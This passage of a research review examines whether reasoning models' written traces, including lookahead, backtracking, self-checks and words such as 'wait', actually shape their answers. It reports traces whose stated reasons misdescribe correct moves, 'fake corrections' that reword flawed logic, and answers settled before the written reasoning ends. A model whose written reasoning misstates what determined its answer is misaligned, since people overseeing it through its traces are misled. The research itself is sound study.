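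Ignoring the deeper positions could also be sensible. If a model misplaces a piece in 15% of the moves it imagines, only about 52% of its positions four plies ahead will be correct, so a player who knows this should rely mainly on the current board. If this explanation is right, the model has learned to weight its search by how reliable it is, and it should give the deeper positions more weight when someone inserts the correct board after each imagined move.

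Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the models no incentive to stop writing lookahead that they do not use, so it can survive training alongside the lines that led to a good move. People find long calculations tiring and tend to drop those that don't help, but a language model has no such incentive unless training supplies one.

The results also fit poorly with the simulation view. People new to a game look only a little way ahead, and they look further as they gain experience. The models write like players who calculate several moves ahead, but they choose moves like beginners. If they are imitating an expert, they imitate the expert's commentary better than the expert's play.

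All of this evidence comes from four-in-a-row, a game that a player can play fairly well mostly by spotting threats. A puzzle in which every first move that looks good fails several steps later would be a clearer test of whether a model can use what it finds deep in the search tree.

### What an abandoned attempt leaves behind

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied backtracking in ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. From this they calculated the failed-step fraction:

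failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

The study generated 16 traces for each question and compared them only with one another, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not distort the result. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for every model and in both subjects. The fraction predicted success more consistently than the length of the trace or the share of it spent on checking.

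Feng and colleagues also used the fraction to choose among answers. They sampled 64 traces for each problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and picked the one with the lowest fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. They describe this as causal evidence, but it shows only that the fraction predicts correct answers well. A trace that happens to start with the right idea will contain few failed attempts, whether or not failed attempts do any harm.

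Their second experiment is a better test of causation. They took 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b that had ended in a wrong answer, and cut each off at the end of a failed attempt. They then had the model continue each trace eight times, with the failed attempt left in place, deleted or replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

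| Failed attempt | Left in place | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed attempt raised the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points. The models were able to solve more of these problems, but leaving the failed attempt in the text made them less likely to do so. Feng and colleagues conclude that current models do not fully "unsee" their earlier mistakes when they backtrack.

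Ruling out a failed branch helps a search algorithm because it leaves fewer branches to try. A model that searched this way should do best with a summary of the failed attempt, which identifies what failed without the distracting details. In all four comparisons, the models did slightly or clearly worse with the summary than with no mention of the attempt. Apparently, either they gained nothing from the information about what not to try, or the mention of the failed idea made them more likely to return to it.

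The size of the effect is probably not typical, since every trace in the experiment ended in a wrong answer. Such traces contain more misleading attempts than most, and restarting from an earlier point would help many of them. Making the same edits to traces that ended correctly would show how often a failed attempt is harmless or even useful. Some of the cuts may also have come before the model wrote that it was giving up, and so before it had backtracked.

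With these reservations, the experiment counts against the idea that written backtracking restores an earlier state. It doesn't favour either of the other two views, since both can explain the result. If each step is a learned response to cues in the text, a long failed attempt supplies many misleading cues. If the model simulates a thinker, the simulated thinker would have the same trouble as people, who find it hard to drop an idea they have just spent ten minutes on.

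The result also complicates the earlier finding that models abandon promising lines of reasoning too early. A model that switches too soon gives up a line that would have worked and keeps the unfinished text in its context during the next attempt.

### Checks that do change the result

Other evidence shows that some steps in a trace work much as their wording suggests. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the two gpt-oss models on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks, the number at which the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) began to fail. Both gpt-oss models reached about 95%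 accuracy on the adapted task at their high reasoning setting.

The study identified six common patterns in the traces, including systematic search, looking for an analogy with a known problem, and planning a strategy as a person would. These three correspond roughly to the search, heuristics and simulation views, so the same model may do different things at different points. But the patterns describe what the text looks like, and the four-in-a-row results show that text can look like a search without working as one.

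In the causal part of the study, the researchers examined passages in which a model plans strategically and checks its own work. They corrected checks the model had got wrong and corrupted checks it had got right, and these edits affected the accuracy of the final solution. The content of the checks therefore matters, which counts against the retrieval version of the heuristics view.

This is compatible with the finding that models ignore their own lookahead. A check ends in a verdict, such as "this move is illegal", which the model can act on in the next line. To use a position four plies deep, the model has to compare it with its alternatives, pass the result up one level and repeat this at each level above. Models may be able to act on a verdict without being able to pass results up through several levels.

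The gpt-oss models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and only a few run for any given token. The study traced much of the checking behaviour to a small set of these experts and found that their combined outputs could make the model start checking. Such a compact trigger could belong to either a learned habit of checking or a search procedure, since search also needs something to start its evaluation step.

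### Good moves beside false descriptions

In some traces, the stated reason for a correct move is wrong. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models on tic-tac-toe, which has so few legal positions (5,478) that a program can work out every best move. They used the type of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with rewards for legal moves, correct format and best moves. The strongest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose a best move in 8% of positions before training and about 76% after.

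Nagar and Tan print several of its traces. In the clearest case, X is to move on this board:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | empty | O | X |
| **Centre** | X | empty | X |
| **Bottom** | O | empty | O |

The model chose the central square, which wins at once by completing the middle row. But in its trace, it wrote that the move could lead to a win along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where O already holds a corner. If this reason had determined the move, the model would have been right by luck. More probably, something in the network had linked this arrangement of pieces to the central square, and the explanation did not affect the choice.

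Two other examples are less convincing than they first appear, because a random move would probably have been optimal too. In the first, O has already lost because X threatens to win on both remaining squares, so any legal move counts as optimal. The model plans several moves ahead to "force a win" for O, misstates the contents of the rows and then plays a move that the program rates as optimal. In the second, the model claims that only one square is empty when there are six, and again plays an optimal move. Four of those six squares lead to a draw with best play, so a random choice would be optimal two times out of three.

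False descriptions also accompany bad moves. In one trace, the model wrote that the board was full when four squares were empty, then left X a winning move. Nagar and Tan do not report how often descriptions and moves fail to match, so the examples show only that this can happen.

Nagar and Tan also used probes to read information from inside the network. Before any training on the game, a probe could identify perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. A probe for the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block, scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strategic information had become no easier to read, even though the model's play had improved enormously. They conclude that training taught the model to make better use of facts already explicit in the prompt, without giving it new strategic concepts.

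A search algorithm's choices also wouldn't depend on how the board is presented. The strongest model chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same position only 57% of the time, and its accuracy fell from about 76% to 50% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. A search that often made mistakes would also be less than perfectly consistent, but the large drop in accuracy between formats is hard to explain unless the model relied on familiar wording.

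The probes read the network at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its trace, so they would miss strategic information that it worked out while writing. The models are also tiny by current standards. The study is best read as showing only that reinforcement learning can produce good play, and traces that mention lookahead, without producing a search.

### Search without words

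A latent reasoning model represents its intermediate steps as vectors instead of written tokens, so it has no written trace in which to imitate the look of a person's search. If such a model still explores options and revises its choice, prose style can't explain the behaviour.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeatedly passes its vectors through the same four layers. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so researchers can stop it after any repetition and read off the answer it would give at that point. Cui and Ye did this after each of 30 repetitions on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions.

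At first, the probability was spread almost evenly over the options. Then one option took the lead, and the model either stayed with it or moved to another. For example, when asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a backtrack whenever one option led for at least three repetitions and a different option later did the same and remained the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Their table lists only wrong options as abandoned, so choosing among the three at random would give about 33%, far below the observed rate.

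The model's probabilities also took longer to settle when the options were harder to tell apart. They kept shifting for 54% more repetitions when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When Cui and Ye removed the correct answer, the probabilities never settled.

These are signs of a process that weighs alternatives, but "search" may be too strong a word for it. All four options are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate any. It also doesn't return to an earlier state, since a backtrack here means only that the leading option has changed, which can happen in any process that adds up evidence over time. Only 52% of the backtracks ended on the correct answer.

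The case for search seemed stronger for Coconut, a latent reasoning model that feeds its last vector back in as the next input. Its developers tested it on puzzles that require following chains of statements such as "every A is a B" to find which category something belongs to. They found that its early vectors gave probability to several branches at once, while later ones concentrated on the branch leading to the answer. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search running in parallel inside the vectors.

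Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this interpretation by training comparison models. One had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back, so it could not pass results from one latent step to the next in the same way. It still showed the same pattern as Coconut. Another kept the feedback but followed a slightly scrambled training schedule, and it showed the reverse pattern, with the probability on the relevant branches falling at greater depth. The pattern therefore depends on the training schedule and does not require the feedback that was supposed to carry out the search.

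Aswal and colleagues then had the models answer without any latent steps. They did the same with CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. The table shows percent accuracy on the category puzzles and school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Puzzles, with latent steps | Puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with latent steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
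| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens instead of feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with scrambled schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On the puzzles, Coconut did just as well without the latent steps that were supposed to contain its search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same in their own versions of Coconut and CODI, which rarely needed any latent steps on two sets of logic puzzles. A small Coconut model had solved 98% of the earlier puzzles, compared with 76% for a model that answered immediately, but only Coconut had learned from worked solutions. They say this explains why Coconut had looked so good. When they trained single models that could answer with latent steps or immediately, Coconut's advantage from using the steps disappeared and CODI's shrank to less than half a percentage point.

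These results don't prove that no search takes place. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the network might search while it reads the prompt. Latent steps can also influence the answer without being necessary for it. Aswal and colleagues found that strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's latent vectors changed its answers to the puzzles more than amplifying random directions did. A model may have a second way to reach the answer that it uses when the first is missing.

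On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI do need their latent steps. For most of the problems the models solved, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a complete correct solution from the vectors, with each intermediate result available before the calculation that used it. Aswal and colleagues caution that intermediate results are also readable in some of their comparison models, so decoding them does not show how the model uses them. Aswal and colleagues also looked for vectors that held two or more different intermediate results at once, as a parallel search might require, and found few in any of the models. These small models therefore showed signs of parallel search on the puzzles, where they hardly needed the latent steps, but few such signs on arithmetic, where they did need them.

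## Whether written doubt and self-correction improve the answer

Editing the checks in gpt-oss's traces changed the accuracy of its solutions, so the content of a check can matter. The written doubt that introduces the check may matter less. A model might need to write "wait" before it can reconsider, or the word might be a learned pattern that appears whether or not the model then reconsiders anything. Even when the model does reconsider, accuracy improves only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

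### What each view expects of "wait"

On the search view, "wait" signals that the model is leaving its current line of reasoning and returning to an earlier step. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea, in which a useful reflection points back to a step that went wrong. If this view is right, a model banned from writing "wait" should still return to earlier steps, using other words, and do about as well as before. Timing should matter much more, because forcing the model to go back should help after an error but waste effort when its reasoning is sound.

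On the simulation view, the word makes the text that follows resemble what a person writes when having second thoughts. Banning it should reduce accuracy unless other human phrases have the same effect. An instruction to write impersonally should reduce accuracy even more, because it removes the simulated thinker as well as the word.

In the heuristics view, writing "wait" is a learned reflex that later steps may or may not use as a cue. If they do, banning the word should make answers worse, and inserting it should trigger a check even when there is nothing to check. If they don't, banning it should only shorten the trace, and moving it elsewhere should have no effect.

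If banning written doubt doesn't make answers worse, that would therefore count against the simulation view and against the view that doubt is a learned habit that improves answers. It would fit both search and a learned habit that doesn't affect the answer. To tell those two apart, researchers need to know whether doubt tends to follow errors and whether the text after it corrects them.

### Banning the words

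Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. They listed about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe", "I" and "we". In one condition, the prompt asked for formal, objective language and told the model to avoid these words. In the other, the program blocked any token that would complete one of them.

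The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems that a single sampled answer solves, and pass@16, the percentage that at least one of 16 answers solves. BIG-Bench Hard mixes reasoning tasks, MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

| Model and test | Pass@1, no ban | Pass@1, prompt | Pass@1, blocked | Pass@16, no ban | Pass@16, prompt | Pass@16, blocked |
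|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 81.3 | 64.2 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
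| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

Banning the markers did the 7B model little harm and often helped it. Its largest gain, on AIME at pass@16, was about three of the 30 problems. The smaller model lost accuracy on both mathematics tests at pass@1. In every comparison, banning random words or words as common as the markers gave a lower pass@1 than banning the markers. This is not very surprising, since the random list included words that are useful in mathematics, such as "first", "total" and "value".

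The experiment also cut every response off at 4,096 tokens. In another study, Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, averaged about 19,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of the traces must have ended before the model reached an answer. A ban that makes a model write less would then help simply by letting it finish. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain is due to the cutoff.

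The models often kept reflecting when the words were blocked. A language model acting as judge found that almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses on GSM8K stayed reflective. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. The prompt, by contrast, removed the reflection from many of the 7B model's GSM8K responses, and pass@1 fell by 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 when the words were blocked. This hints that the checking had some value, whether or not the words did. However, the prompt made "wait" more frequent on MMLU-Pro, so it is a poor test of what happens when a model stops sounding like a person.

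Experiments that alter the network's activity also suggest that models don't need much of the doubt they express. *Reflection Steering* (2026) weakened activations associated with reflection, which cut reasoning tokens by 16.9% on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, lost only 0.1 points on the MATH-500 test. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) suppressed groups of experts in the same model. Suppressing the reflection experts made the model express fewer doubts but write 5% more tokens, while suppressing the planning experts shortened its traces by 22%. Whether the model starts another round of checking therefore seems to depend more on planning than on expressing doubt.

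Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, changed the wording during training instead. They call words such as "wait" and "hmm" aha markers, and phrases that confirm progress, such as "I'm checking", flow markers. A language model reworded a set of traces from the first style into the second, keeping every calculation, dead end and correction in its original order. They then trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs, and the teacher was a copy of the model that could also see reference material. With the reworded traces as part of that material, the average score on two mathematics competitions rose from 60.8% to 61.3% for the 8B model and from 57.5% to 58.6% for the 4B model.

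These gains are small, and the wording may not have caused them, because the reworded traces also came with an instruction to reason confidently. At test time, the models received the ordinary instruction and could still write "wait". The experiment shows that training traces don't need to contain "wait", but it doesn't test what happens when a trained model is prevented from writing it.

### Where the word comes from and what sets it off

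In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often 18 open models wrote "wait" after reinforcement learning. All 18 were trained directly from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, although the unfamiliar prompt format had lowered its starting score. The models did not replace "wait" with any of the other reflective openings the study looked for.

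By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started from such a base model and were then trained on written reasoning traces began to use "wait". In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions, the word first became common in the middle of training, when the data began to include reasoning traces. The sudden rise of "wait" in R1-Zero could therefore have come from reinforcement learning amplifying a habit that the base model already had, rather than creating a new one.

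Kou and colleagues also tested whether doubt follows errors. They gave models a series of correct steps or the same series with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a reflection marker appeared within the next two sentences. Their measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of errors followed by a marker) − z(share of correct steps followed by a marker),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If a model doubts 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, d′ is about 1.1. If it doubts both equally often, d′ is 0.

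Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 more likely to write markers of doubt in general, and also made those markers more sensitive to errors. This sensitivity is hard to explain if the model only imitates the wording of doubt. But an arithmetic slip is easy to notice, and a learned heuristic could respond to it as well as a search could.

### How often a second look repairs the answer

Suppose a share a of first answers is right, a second look repairs a share r of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share h of the right ones. Then

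change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that in an accurate model, even a small rate of spoiling right drafts (h) can cancel a much larger rate of repairing wrong ones (r). A system trained to reflect in *REIN* (2026) repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%), raising its accuracy by 1.9 points. If 95% of its drafts had been right, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points.

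The largest count of how often reflection changes a model's answer is in *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and had a language model mark every place where a trace reached a candidate answer. They counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, which leaves out any doubts before the first answer. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

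The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because most first answers were already right. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. The text after the first candidate answer had apparently removed more than half of the errors, although the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it reached a proper answer.

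Training experiments suggest less benefit from self-correction. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces that contained one to six candidate answers, using the same number of tokens each time. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Adding more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting. Kang and colleagues also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3.

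Studies of failed corrections partly explain this. *FoE* (2026) finds that "fake correction", in which the model rewords its text but keeps the same faulty logic, becomes common in the later solutions within a trace. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), QwQ's checks after its first answer fixed none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. A learned habit of writing corrections could easily lead a model back to a the same idea in new words, whereas a search program would not return to a branch it had ruled out just because the description had changed.

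There is evidence on the other side. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible contradiction from those a model makes when nothing has obviously gone wrong. The second kind is largely absent in ordinary models but appears consistently in reasoning models. The comparison includes only traces that recovered and ended correctly, so it doesn't show how often this kind of doubt fails to improve the answer.

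Training can also improve correction. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), training raised the rate at which Olmo-3-7B-Instruct corrected wrong attempts at science questions from about 29% to about 51%. The questions came from its training set, so some of the gain may come from remembered answers. The rate fell for Qwen3-8B on programming problems.

### Asking for a second answer

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, showed people and models an earlier answer and let them keep or revise it. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while people rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. On questions about time, R1 fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, while people rose from 38.2% to 40.0%. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for newer models in the GPT-5 series.

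They conclude that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer without outside information. But the people in the study improved without outside information. Redoing a sum, for example, can reveal a mistake without any new numbers. R1's first answer also came after a long trace that may have contained several checks, so the study measures what another look adds after that reasoning.

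d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of strategy in the middle of a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a real change of strategy, and only 6.31% did. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%.

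Most of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. More than four fifths of the traces with a change were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved by any method. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Comparing traces for the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 points. On crosswords, traces with a change did better in the raw figures. Like the abandoned steps that Feng and colleagues counted, the remaining difference does not show that changing did harm.

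After the model's first answer, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted it again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. Mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, but the gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

On mathematics, the second pass corrected 50,574 of about 217,000 wrong answers and changed 23,500 of about 103,000 right answers to wrong ones. Both rates are close to 23%. Accuracy rose because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones, and it seems to have barely distinguished between the two. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose almost 14 percentage points. A second pass with a neutral instruction would show whether the word "wait" contributed anything beyond another attempt.

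The gains were larger when the model had been uncertain about its next tokens, so a program could use uncertainty to decide when to ask for reconsideration. The models' own changes of strategy were still not reliably helpful in those cases. Kim and colleagues steered a small model towards conversational surprise and also found that outside intervention can help. In both experiments, the researchers prompted the reconsideration, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model can recognise by itself when to reconsider.

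### Longer thinking and cognitive bias

If a trace works like human deliberation, more of it should weaken the errors that people make when they answer quickly. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on 30 short management decisions covering six biases. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each decision had one version with the misleading feature and one without, and the model chose an option on a scale with n points. The bias score is

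s = k × (mean choice with the feature − mean choice without it) / (n − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models and requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. The models' token use did not follow these limits closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest of the three. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the number of tokens each model actually used.

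The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as thinking increased. Reasoning models scored an average of 0.031 higher on bias than ordinary models from the same families, a difference that could easily be chance. Anchoring was the only human bias the models clearly showed, with a mean score of +0.163. The framing score was −0.336, which means that presenting a choice as a gain or a loss moved the models in the opposite direction from people.

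This is some evidence against the simulation view, since a simulated thinker should have human biases before thinking and weaker ones afterwards. The evidence is limited because the study used only five decisions per bias and some models hardly varied how much they thought. The score can also penalise sensible choices. Kraishan notes that someone who only maximised expected value would produce the reversed result for loss aversion.

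Asking the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and fell just short of statistical significance. Longer thinking had no such effect. If the difference holds up in a larger study, it would fit the heuristics view, in which the right cue helps a model more than extra thinking time does.

### The vestigial reasoning hypothesis

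According to the vestigial reasoning hypothesis, reasoning traces contain text that no longer does anything useful, like vestigial organs in animals. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a whole output, so it also reinforces phrases that happened to appear in successful outputs.

Suppose a model writes 16 outputs for one question and 8 are right. With DeepSeek's formula, each right output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The phrase "let me double-check" appears in 6 of the right outputs and 3 of the wrong ones, because the model tends to write it when it is using a good method. The advantages of the outputs containing the phrase sum to 6 − 3 = +3, so training makes the phrase more likely, even if deleting it would not have changed any answer. Once nearly every output contains the phrase, the positive and negative advantages roughly cancel and this effect disappears. Training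 doesn't remove the phrase either, because the reward doesn't depend on length.

A phrase can also start as a useful cue and later stop helping. Early in training, the model may need to write out a check. If it later learns to do the same check within a forward pass, it may still write out the check.

To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to ban the phrase at several stages of training. If the ban lowers accuracy early in training but not at the end, the phrase is fully vestigial, meaning it once helped but no longer does. If the ban never lowers accuracy, the phrase never helped and spread only because it happened to appear in successful answers. A small penalty per token should then remove the phrase without lowering accuracy, although it might also teach the model to compress useful steps into abbreviations of its own. Researchers could also add a meaningless phrase to half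 of the training examples and test whether reinforcement learning makes it more common in proportion to its chance association with success. The hypothesis would fail for "wait" if banning the word lowered accuracy even though the model had ample room to finish and adopted no substitute wording.

The evidence is mixed. The hypothesis fits the harmless bans, the origin of "wait" in training data, and the word's increase during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, from 4.9 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0. But leftovers are evidently avoidable, because the word did not become more frequent when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with a different recipe, and their own training removed it from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning.

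The correlation is also uncertain. On mathematics, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces that changed strategy did worse than others on the same problem, and Feng and colleagues found that traces with more abandoned steps also did worse. If "wait" follows the same pattern, training that rewards success should make it rarer. Its spread in OLMo-3 would then need another explanation, such as a training method that favours longer outputs or a real benefit at that stage.

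### Mid-sized open models and frontier models

For open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, the results favour the policy version of the heuristics view. These models have learned when to check, and their doubt responds to errors to some extent, but the checks usually repeat the first answer and often fail to repair a wrong one. The bans do not count against the search view, because a model could search without writing the banned word. The fake corrections do count against it, as does the finding that a second pass is as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. The simulation view fares worst, because the models can drop much of the human wording with little loss in performance.

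Stopping at the first answer made Qwen3-8B less accurate, which is also hard to reconcile with the retrieval version. Something in the later text helps, at least on problems where the first answer is wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 is much larger, and its rechecking also mostly confirms the answer it already had. There is little evidence about the leading closed models, because outsiders cannot block words in a hidden trace and the tests of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 measured only answers. The most accurate models also get few first answers wrong, so even excellent self-correction would rarely change their results on ordinary tests. The developers of closed models could test self-correction directly by planting errors in the traces of hard problems and counting how many the model repairs, with and without its usual words of doubt.

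## Whether the answer is settled before the trace ends

The checks that follow a model's first written answer rarely change it. The model may have settled on that answer before writing it down, in which case some of the earlier reasoning had no effect on it either. Researchers look for this by stopping a trace partway and asking the model for its answer, or by reading the answer from the model's activations.

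### Early answers, idle text and misstated causes

Debates about these experiments often run three claims together:

- **Early answer:** if someone stopped the model partway through the trace, it would already give its final answer.
- **Idle text:** changing or deleting the later steps would leave the answer as it is.
- **Misstated cause:** read as English, the trace gives a false account of what determined the answer.

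Each can be true without the others. A chess program that has searched for one second may already rank first the move it will choose after a minute. The rest of the search is not idle, though, because finding a strong reply by the opponent would have changed the choice. Text can also be idle but accurate, as when someone who remembers that 17 × 6 = 102 adds a correct check. A student who has seen the answer key may invent an intermediate result that leads to the known answer, then calculate the answer from it. The working misstates where the answer came from, but the last step does use the invented number.

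### Finding the last change of answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut traces off after every sentence and made the model answer at once. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b. If A₀ is the answer before any reasoning and Aᵢ the answer after sentence i, the last change comes right after sentence

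t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁.

Suppose the forced answers run C, B, C, D, D, D. The last change is the switch to D, and the sentences after it don't change the answer. The brief switch to B may be noise, so Datta and colleagues also calculated their results without such short-lived answers.

Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. But the rate varied widely by task. The model usually settled on its answer early when choosing a software tool, keeping its initial choice in almost 98% of traces. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, it changed its answer at least once in about 81% of traces.

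Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, restricted their study to traces that made a difference. They dropped a trace if the model could answer correctly without it, or if it raised the model's confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. The remaining traces came from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B, on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ. They call the sentence with the largest jump,

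pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

the commitment boundary. Every trace has a largest jump, so the definition alone doesn't show that models commit suddenly. The better evidence is the size of the jump. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on the MATH-500 test, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In some traces, the model was confident in a different answer before the boundary. On MATH-500, these traces from gpt-oss-20b were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem mostly shared the same temporary answers. This fits both a search that considers real alternatives and the heuristics view, since the same question would trigger the same tempting wrong answers each time.

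*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven benchmarks. The model's internal commitment to an answer coincided with the appearance of an explicit answer in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

If a model settles on its answer halfway through the trace, that counts against a simulation view on which the doubts it writes afterwards express an open question. It counts less against the search view, because a search that stops too late would look the same, and outcome-based rewards don't penalise stopping late. The search view depends on whether checks made after the model has settled could still have changed the answer.

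### Whether the later text can still change the answer

Scalena and colleagues tested this by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, shifting each chosen number by 1 to 5. In one condition, they corrupted numbers up to the boundary and deleted everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

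| Share of numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
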